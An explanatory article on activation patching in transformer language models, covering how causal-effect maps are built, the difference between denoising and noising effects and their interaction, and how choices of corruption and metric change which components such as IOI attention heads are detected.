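# What causal-effect maps from activation patching reveal about the algorithms inside neural networks

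## What is activation patching, and what does a causal-effect map show?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network affect its output. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal state with the value it had on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every state gives a table of causal effects, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations people can follow. Researchers have so far used it mostly on language models, for example to look for where a model recalls a fact or where a gender stereotype enters a prediction.

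Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) points out that although a network may be opaque, it is a closed system under the experimenter's full control. The experimenter can read every number in it, set any of them and run it again. Unlike an epidemiologist, the experimenter doesn't have to worry about causes that nobody recorded. The hard part is working out what a large set of measured effects reveals about the computation behind them.

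### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each component of a layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The paper calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each token position has its own stream, and the tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines* compares these streams to parallel lanes.

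Attention heads carry information from lane to lane. A head working at one position assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, reads something from the streams of the heavily weighted ones, and adds it to its own stream. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) stay within a lane. Each contains thousands of simple units called neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. At every position, then, one layer does this:

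state after the layer = state before it + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds

In these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so information moves up through the layers and rightward through the sentence. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines their relative odds.

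A site is any place in the network whose value the experimenter can replace. It can be as small as one neuron or as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position.

### One experiment, step by step

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences like this one:

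"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

A competent reader finishes the sentence with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and items. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names.

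A patching experiment needs a second sentence in which that choice comes out differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, get one by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and John receives it. The original sentence is the clean input and the altered one is the corrupted input. The two need to match closely because a language model does many things at once on any sentence. Some of its components respond to the text being English, others respond to a name being due next, and others favour common names over rare ones. These processes run in much the same way on both sentences, so copying a state from one to the other mostly leaves them unchanged and mainly affects whatever depends on the changed name.

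*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that what the experiment traces depends on which two prompts are paired. If the network is completing "The Colosseum is in", replacement states from "The Louvre is in" trace where the model handles the landmark, while states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" trace where it handles the language of the prompt.

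With a pair of sentences in hand, the experiment takes three runs. The numbers here are invented.

1. **Clean run.** The experimenter runs the network on the clean sentence and saves its internal states. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.
2. **Corrupted run.** The network runs on the corrupted sentence. The experimenter still reads Mary minus John, and now gets −1.
3. **Patched run.** The network runs on the corrupted sentence again, but when the computation reaches one chosen site, the experimenter overwrites the state there with the saved clean one. Say the site is the residual stream at the final "to" after layer 8. The logit difference is 2.

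A patch affects everything downstream of it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as one that computes each state in the usual order, substitutes the given value at each patching location, and then continues. In the example, layers 9 to 12 run as normal on a clean state in the last lane and corrupted states in the others.

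To put effects from different prompts on one scale, Zhang and Nanda follow Wang and colleagues in normalising them:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With the invented numbers, this is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. The denominator is the total effect, which is the change in the metric when the whole input switches from corrupted to clean. This one patch recovered three quarters of that effect. A score of 1 means the patch restored the full clean logit difference, and a score of 0 means it left the difference unchanged from the corrupted run.

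Scores usually fall between those two values, but they can fall outside them. A patch that pushed the logit difference down to −1.4 would score −0.1. If the patched network had no preference between the names, its logit difference would be 0 and its score would be 0.25, not 0. When the network's answers to the two prompts barely differ, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes in the logit difference produce large changes in the score. Experimenters therefore want pairs of prompts on which the network gives clearly different answers.

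Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, which measures something different and often gives a different value.

### From one number to a map

The example sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so patching the residual stream after every layer at every position takes 168 patched runs. The scores form a grid. The small extract below again uses invented numbers, and includes an extra row for the states before the first layer.

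| State patched | first "John" | second "John" | "drink" | final "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after layer 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| after layer 8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| after layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Much of this grid can be predicted from the network's architecture without running the experiment. The first "John" comes before the changed word, so its states are identical in both runs and swapping them does nothing. Before layer 1, the two sentences differ only at the second "John" (a "Mary" in the corrupted version), so patching there restores the clean sentence. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the final position. The informative cells are the ones in between. In this made-up case, the effect is at the second "John" until layer 4 and has mostly moved to the final position by layer 8, so attention heads somewhere between those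 layers must have moved it.

Newer architectures also produce blank regions in these maps. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) includes patching experiments on Gemma-4-E4B-it, a Google model with 42 layers. Its last 18 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers, so no later computation uses the states at non-final positions from layer 23 onward. A map of that model would show zeros at those positions and layers for any behaviour.

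Each cell in a grid can also stand for an attention head. Zhang and Nanda patch the output of one head at a time, at all positions together, which gives a 12-by-12 grid for GPT-2 small. They average over 500 prompts and count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean. Finer grids take more compute. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that each data point takes one forward pass (one full run of the network). GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so a grid with a cell for each neuron at each of 14 positions would take over half a million runs. For large networks or fine grids, researchers often use gradient-based approximations instead. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) does this in its layer-by-token heatmaps for two robot-control models. Anyone who wants to try the exact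 procedure on a small model can start from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook built around the IOI task.

The best-known map of this kind comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt but added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The map showed two bright regions. One was in the last layers at the last token, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to produce an answer. Restoring a single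 state in that region, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, or about 0.47 on the normalised scale.

### What one bright cell tells the reader

Suppose the cell for the final "to" after layer 8 is bright. This means that changing this state changes the answer, for this contrast between inputs. That is more than a correlation, because the experimenter changed only the state. Still, any disturbance of the same size might have moved the output. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* includes two relevant controls. One replaces a state with itself, which should change nothing. The other adds a random perturbation of equal size, and the paper adjusts its reported effects for what that perturbation does.

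The cell does not show that layer 8 computes who gets the drink. The state after layer 8 is a sum of everything that eight layers have added, so its clean version carries the results of every clean computation upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda call it a crucial intuition that a patched component has already received clean versions of everything before it. The decisive step may have happened at layer 3 in another lane, with layer 8 only passing the result along.

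The words "for this contrast" also restrict the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses the components that make the model answer with a country's name, because they do the same thing on both prompts. A dark cell can therefore belong to a component that the answer depends on completely.

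Activation patching doesn't show what a component computes. A chapter of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching allows "definitive causal claims" and that a score near 1 marks a component as a sufficient mediator of the information under study. Both statements are true only in a narrow sense. Patching shows the effect of one particular intervention, and a score near 1 means that restoring the component's clean state was enough to bring back the answer on the tested prompts, in a run that was otherwise corrupted. Meng and colleagues used the early bright region in their map only to propose a hypothesis, that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall stored facts about the subject. They ran separate experiments on it, including one that rewrote a model's weights to plant a new fact.

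### Origins and names

Researchers arrived at activation patching from several directions within about two years, which is why it has so many names. One approach came from causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug's side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. (The paper first circulated in April 2020 as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.) After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 rated "he" about 0.14 times as likely as "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio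 rose to about 13. The indirect effect of a neuron is the change in this ratio when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had with "man". Vig and colleagues drew the effects of the individual heads of GPT-2 small as a heatmap, in which a few heads in the middle layers stood out.

In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They too copied a vector from one run into another, but they began with a guess about the network's procedure and checked whether the swap changed the output as the guess predicted. In 2021 Geiger and Potts, with Hanson Lu and Thomas Icard, turned this into a general method. Meng and colleagues then called their own version, which adds noise to the subject, causal tracing.

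| Name | The network runs on | The replacement state comes from | The experimenter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues) | a prompt with a stereotyped profession | the same prompt with "man" or "woman" | the change in the odds between pronouns |
| Interchange intervention (Geiger and colleagues) | a "base" input | a "source" input | whether the output is the predicted one |
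| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | a prompt with noise on its subject | the same prompt without noise | the probability of the right answer |

The words "base" and "source" are from *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later statement of the theory behind interchange interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda treat all three names as labels for activation patching, along with a fourth, resample ablation. They advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it for the version with noise and others for any copying of clean states into a corrupted run. The operation inside the network is nearly the same in every row, but the rows differ in where the second run comes from and what the experimenter hopes to learn. The interchange intervention has a distinct aim, since the experimenter must have a proposed algorithm before starting.

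### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm here means a description of the variables a network computes to get from input to output, the operations it uses to compute them, and the order in which it does so. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a graph for one task, with variables as nodes and arrows showing which variables influence which others.

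Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested an algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The algorithm first computes the relation between the two swapped words, which is its only intermediate variable. It then returns that relation, reversed if the sentences contain "not".

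A network could give the same answers without any such variable by memorising, for each pair of words, the right label with "not" and the right label without it. The two networks would give identical answers on the memorised pairs, even though they run different algorithms. They would behave differently on a pair that never appeared with "not" in their training data. The network that computes the relation should still label it correctly, but the other would have no memorised label to use.

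A causal-effect map lists places and the sizes of effects, but it does not name variables or operations. Its rows follow the order of the layers, but effects need not appear along them in the order of the computation's steps. Mueller and colleagues state that identifying influential components does not amount to mechanistic understanding. Getting from the map to an algorithm raises three questions. What does the number in a cell measure, given that the experimenter takes it with the rest of the network in one particular condition? Are the numbers right, meaning that they would be similar under another reasonable choice of prompts and metric, and that fast estimates agree with the effects found by running every patch? If they are right, how much can we infer from them about which algorithm the network runs?

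## What exactly does one cell of the map measure?

A cell compares two runs of the network that differ only in the state of one site. In the IOI example, both runs used the corrupted sentence, and the patch put a clean state into one of them. The experimenter could instead run the network on the clean sentence and overwrite the site with its corrupted state. Even with the same site and sentences, one experiment can give zero while the other gives the total effect.

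### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(rest, site) be the metric when the network runs on the sentence named first and the site's state comes from the sentence named second. Two sentences give four possible runs. The logit differences below continue the invented IOI example and add one new value, 0.5, for the run the experimenter hasn't made yet.

| Run | Network runs on | Site's state comes from | Mary minus John |
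|---|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | clean sentence | clean sentence | 3 |
| Y(corrupted, clean) | corrupted sentence | clean sentence | 2 |
| Y(clean, corrupted) | clean sentence | corrupted sentence | 0.5 |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | corrupted sentence | corrupted sentence | −1 |

Each effect is a difference between two of these runs:

- total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 4
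- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 3
- noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) = 2.5
- direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 1.5

Denoising and noising both measure an indirect effect, which is the effect that changing the sentence has through the site. The direct effect is the effect that changing the sentence has while the site stays corrupted. It is "direct" only in the sense that it bypasses this one site, and it may pass through every other component in the network.

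The definition of the indirect effect comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Measuring a direct effect is simple in principle, because the experimenter can hold the intermediate variable fixed and change the cause. The same method can't isolate the indirect effect, because holding a variable fixed can't block the direct path while leaving the indirect one open. Pearl instead leaves the cause unchanged and sets the intermediate variable to the value it would have had if the cause had changed. In the example of the drug that leads patients to take aspirin, the doctor withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery is then due to the aspirin.

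No doctor can run this experiment as described, because learning how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment requires treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Much of Pearl's paper is about the assumptions under which ordinary data can replace the missing measurement. With a neural network, the experimenter can run both sentences and save every state, and so can measure all four numbers in the table. Denoising is Pearl's experiment carried out literally, with the corrupted sentence as the absence of treatment and the site's state as the dose of aspirin.

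### Denoising and noising answer different questions

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of which states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of which are necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score other models' answers), makes the same distinction. It uses noising by default to find the components that must be intact, and offers denoising to find those that can flip the model's preference on their own.

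Both words are relative to the state of the rest of the network. For example, take a component M and a parallel route B, which consists of everything that can carry the same information around M. M and B each have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose the output depends on them in one of three ways.

| Output | Both clean | Only M clean | Only B clean | Both corrupted | Denoising M | Noising M | Interaction |
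|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| average of M and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total effect is 1 in every row. With "or", restoring M alone brings back the answer, so denoising gives 1. Corrupting M in a clean run changes nothing because B still supplies the answer, so a noising map would show no effect at M. With "and", corrupting M destroys the answer, but restoring M alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. The two experiments agree only for the average.

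*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the "and" case, taken from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. The treatment works, but its direct and indirect effects in Pearl's sense are both zero. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing while the proteins stay inactive, and the indirect effect is zero because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug.

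The table also shows that the effects in a map can't always be read as shares of the total effect. B has the same effects as M in each row. In the "and" network, noising either one therefore produces the whole total effect, and denoising either one produces none of it. The reverse holds in the "or" network. The effects of M and B add up to the total only for the average.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect both patterns in real transformers, an "and" where a later attention head depends on an earlier one and an "or" where a backup head can replace another head. They describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising one site at a time identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising identifies only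 the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted, and the neuron responds only to both together. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment would get a correct map that omits most of the circuit.

### The difference between them is an interaction

The last column of the table is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

interaction = [Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)] − [Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)]

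The first bracket is the effect of the site's state when the rest of the network is clean, and the second is its effect when the rest is corrupted. Rearranging gives

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

and, since the noising and direct effects add up to the total,

total effect = denoising effect + direct effect + interaction

In the invented IOI example, the interaction is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the total is 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove these identities for a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The algebra holds for any four numbers arranged this way, and the result is useful because it lets a researcher interpret the gap between two maps. A positive interaction means that the site's clean state has more effect when the rest of the network is also clean, and a negative one means that it has less,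 for instance because other components already do the same job.

An interaction can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older people. Similarly, a component can push towards the right answer in a clean run and away from it in a corrupted run. A single cell measures only one of these two effects, and readers can't infer the other from it.

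Denoising is no more correct a measurement than noising. The interaction belongs to M and B jointly, and noising assigns all of it to the site under test while denoising assigns none. In the "and" network, a denoising map is therefore blank at both the component and its partner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and describe noising as inflated or deflated by the interaction, which suggests that denoising is the better measurement. But they advise against trying to remove the interaction and recommend measuring it as information about the network. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who made the same case to epidemiologists in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Measuring the interaction takes one more patched run per site, because the same two unpatched runs can be used for every site.

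### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to the effect measured in either experiment, depending on the paper. Pearl defined it with the cause held at its reference value, which makes it the denoising effect when the corrupted sentence is the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in epidemiology and use it for the noising effect, noting the conflict in a footnote. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling both effects natural and adding another word to each.

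| Experiment | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect |
| Noising | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |

Pearl's version of the noising effect follows from the definition, because corrupting a site in a clean run is the same experiment as denoising with the two sentences swapped. Pearl shows that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect, so the two experiments agree and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

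Recent papers have added more names. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) scores attention heads by a "causal indirect effect" on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. The corrupted prompt replaces the example pairs with mismatched ones such as "House" and "Cold", and the score is the rise in the probability of the right answer when the experimenter patches a head's clean state into that prompt. This is denoising, except that the patched state is an average over many clean prompts, which generally no single prompt would produce. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid averaged states in their IOI analysis because the pure indirect effect and the interaction are undefined without a matching input. The safest way to find out what a published cell measures is to ignore its name and check which prompt the network was running on and where the patched state came from.

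### Why a transformer always has a parallel route

In a transformer, every attention head and every MLP layer has a route B, the path around the patched site shown in the table, because the residual stream is a running sum. Patching one head replaces one term of that sum. The vector from the layer below and the outputs of the neighbouring heads still come from the original sentence, and later layers receive the sum of all these terms. When the patched site is the whole residual stream at one token position, information can still bypass it through the streams at the other positions.

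A parallel route doesn't by itself produce an interaction, as the average shows. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for when it does. Call the change in the component's output between the two sentences δM, and the change in everything that bypasses it δB. Both are vectors in the residual stream. Then

interaction = δM · H · δB

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how far a function departs from a straight line. The size of the interaction can be at most the length of δM times the length of δB times the largest curvature in that region.

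As a one-dimensional example, suppose that the later layers turn a number z in the stream into z + z², and that z is 0 on the corrupted sentence. On the clean sentence, M adds 1 to z and B adds 2. The output is 0 with both corrupted, 2 with only M clean, 6 with only B clean and 12 with both clean. Denoising M therefore gives 2, while noising it gives 12 − 6 = 6, three times as much. The interaction is 4, the product of the two changes (1 × 2) and the second derivative (2). If both changes were a tenth as large, denoising would give 0.11 and noising 0.15, a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 3. If the later layers passed z on unchanged, the two effects would be equal however large the changes were.

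In a real transformer, the curvature comes from the softmax inside the attention heads, the nonlinear functions in the MLP neurons and the normalisation steps between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction in six heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, by moving each head's patched state gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the interaction grew roughly linearly with the distance moved. The formula predicts this when δM grows, δB stays fixed and the average curvature changes little.

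The size of the interaction therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the component, and it can be larger when the prompts move the network's states further apart. This may explain why some of the earliest work could ignore the interaction. Vig and colleagues used sentences that differed in a single pronoun, "she" or "he", and found nearly equal effects in the two directions across attention heads. Their framework assumed that there was no interaction.

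### How far the two maps disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran exact denoising and noising on every attention head for several standard tasks and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | How the prompts in a pair differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
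| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | the same names in exchanged roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | prompts from Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | the two final digits of a year | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | all the names, with none repeated in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | as above | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | as above | 0.10 |

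In the Greater-Than task, the model reads, for example, that an event lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second year with a number above 32. In the corrupted prompt, 01 replaces 32.

A correlation of 0.15 means that a head's rank on one map barely predicts its rank on the other. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because most heads do little on any one task, and a rank correlation gives the order among those heads as much weight as the order among the important ones. But the rankings also differ at the top. With unrelated names, the head that ranks first under denoising in GPT-2 small ranks twelfth under noising.

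Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between prompts. The prompts for subject–verb agreement are very similar, so the interaction is small and the maps agree. IOI with unrelated names changes much more of the sentence. Greater-Than fits this account less well, because its correlation is barely above 0.5 even though its prompts differ in only one number.

The formulas allow another explanation. When the names are swapped, both sentences are valid examples of the task, so the experimenter can call either one clean. Exchanging the labels also reverses the metric, from Mary minus John to John minus Mary. Noising under one labelling is then the same experiment as denoising under the other, and the interaction changes sign. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, the average noising and denoising maps are identical, however large the interaction is on each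 pair. Randomly generated pairs come close to this if both orders are about equally common. Greater-Than lacks this symmetry because the corrupted year always ends in 01. IOI with unrelated names also lacks it, since the corrupted sentence has no right answer.

The published correlations compare effects averaged over prompts, so they can't show how much of the agreement comes from small interactions and how much from interactions that cancel across prompts. If the interactions are small, one map is also enough for a single prompt, but if they cancel, a researcher who patches one IOI sentence in one direction can get a misleading result even when the dataset's average maps agree almost perfectly.

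### Test programs without interactions

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, produces such networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a public collection for this kind of test. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

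This happens because the compiler, Tracr, gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation takes as input only the variables the program assigns to it. A patched variable can interact with its parallel route only if some operation combines it with something else that also differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Most of these programs have no such operation, so the effects add, as they do for the average of M and B.

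On those 99 programs, noising and denoising give the same map, so a circuit-finding method that uses only noising loses nothing there, even though it would miss one of two redundant components in GPT-2. Its score still shows whether it can find components whose effects add up, and can expose programming errors or bad approximations. But the score provides no evidence about the "and" and "or" cases, where the choice of direction matters most. The 30 programs with some interaction are a harder test, though averaging over all 129 would mostly hide the difference.

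### Why the cells need not add up

If a patch covers every route to the output, there is nothing left for it to interact with. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of sites a complete cut. One kind is the final position after the last layer, since the logits depend on nothing else. The other is the residual stream at every position of one layer, provided that the two sentences have the same length and their tokens line up. Once all those states are clean, the rest of the network produces exactly the output of the clean run, so the denoising effect equals the total effect. The same argument applies to noising, so the direct effect and the interaction are both zero.

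This guarantee assumes that each layer uses only the states from the previous layer. Gemma-4-E4B-it violates this assumption because its last 18 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers. If we patched every position at one of those late layers, the reused information would still come from the corrupted sentence.

Most maps patch one position at a time, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call a partial cut. They compare this with patching a whole layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba language model, using the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The two versions of the review differ in the adjective ("sweet") and the verb ("cherished"), and the metric compares "terrible" with "great" as the next word of a concluding sentence. Patching all of layer 2 gives the total effect. Patching either word alone at that layer gives about half, because the other word stays unpatched.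 By layer 10, patching the verb's position gives only 0.09 of the total effect.

Here the halves add up to roughly the whole, as they do for the average of M and B. Tanyel and Ayvaz also have evidence that positions often behave this way. Across maps of six small models, they tested whether a position had a larger effect when they patched it together with another part of the sentence. Where it did, the median gain was only 0.002 of the total effect. But the parts need not add up, and patching only some positions can even have a larger effect than patching all of them. In Pythia-410m, another small language model, patching the adjective and verb positions together at layer 15 restored 121.7% of the total effect on a similar sentiment task, so switching the rest of the sentence to clean as well reduces the effect. Of the seven models in that experiment, only Pythia-410m went above 100%.

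Adding up effects across layers makes even less sense. In the invented IOI grid, patching every position after layer 4 would give a score of 1, and so would patching every position after layer 8. The same information passes through the second "John", which is bright in the early rows, and then through the final "to", which is bright in the later ones, so adding the two rows counts it twice.

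## How much does the map depend on the experimenter's choices?

Two experimenters who patch in the same direction can still draw different maps of the same behaviour in the same network. Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically study why. They repeated published denoising experiments in models of up to 6 billion parameters, on tasks including IOI, factual recall and arithmetic, and varied the corruption, the metric and the number of layers they patched at once.

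### Corrupting the input

Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject. The main alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five adjacent layers. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens concentrated the effects more than noise did.

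Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corruption method changed which attention heads they detected on IOI in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John", patched one head at a time and measured the probability of the correct name. Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to the heads below.

| Role of the heads | Heads in group | Detected with a swapped token | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
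| Name movers: copy a name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers: push against that name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads: steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads: signal that a name is repeated | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads: also signal the repetition | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Patching with each corruption found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. Both missed most of the name movers, the heads that write the answer, but this depended on which word was corrupted. When the researchers changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", nearly every combination of corruption and metric detected all three name movers. Their explanation is that changing the second "John" alters which of the two names the network should pick, while changing the other two words alters the names themselves, so the patches trace different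 information.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the mechanism they are trying to measure. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping a token preserves this pattern with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 0.49 of the total effect under noise, compared with 1.04 with a swapped token. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever a matching replacement exists.

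Changing the amount of noise can also change the resulting circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that agreement between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2.

Experimenters who corrupt prompts by swapping tokens must still choose which swap to make. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small under three corruptions of IOI sentences. Replacing one name with an unrelated one gave strong effects at early positions and at the last two. Exchanging the two names moved the strong effects towards the middle of the sentence and added a band of negative ones. Replacing only the subject of the second sentence gave a fainter map. Each heatmap has its own colour scale, with limits set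 near its largest effects, at 3.23, 5.48 and 1.25 logits respectively. Two cells of the same shade in different maps can therefore differ more than fourfold in effect size. Each map averages only eight prompts, so its finer details may not hold with more prompts, but the differences in scale are large.

Each pair of prompts traces something different, so none of these maps is wrong. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, swaps either the letter of the right answer or its content, and a network could handle the two in different places.

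### The metric

Probability is the most intuitive metric, but it can hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises its logit by 2, with all other logits unchanged, brings the probability to about 0.19, a gain of 0.16. A patch that lowers the logit by 2 brings it to 0.004, a loss of 0.026. Both patches change the logit by the same amount, but the first changes the probability about six times as much.

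Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem. The right name's average probability in their corrupted runs was 0.03, and a head had to score below −0.027 to count as a negative detection. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so they missed it when they used probability, but they detected both with the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable.

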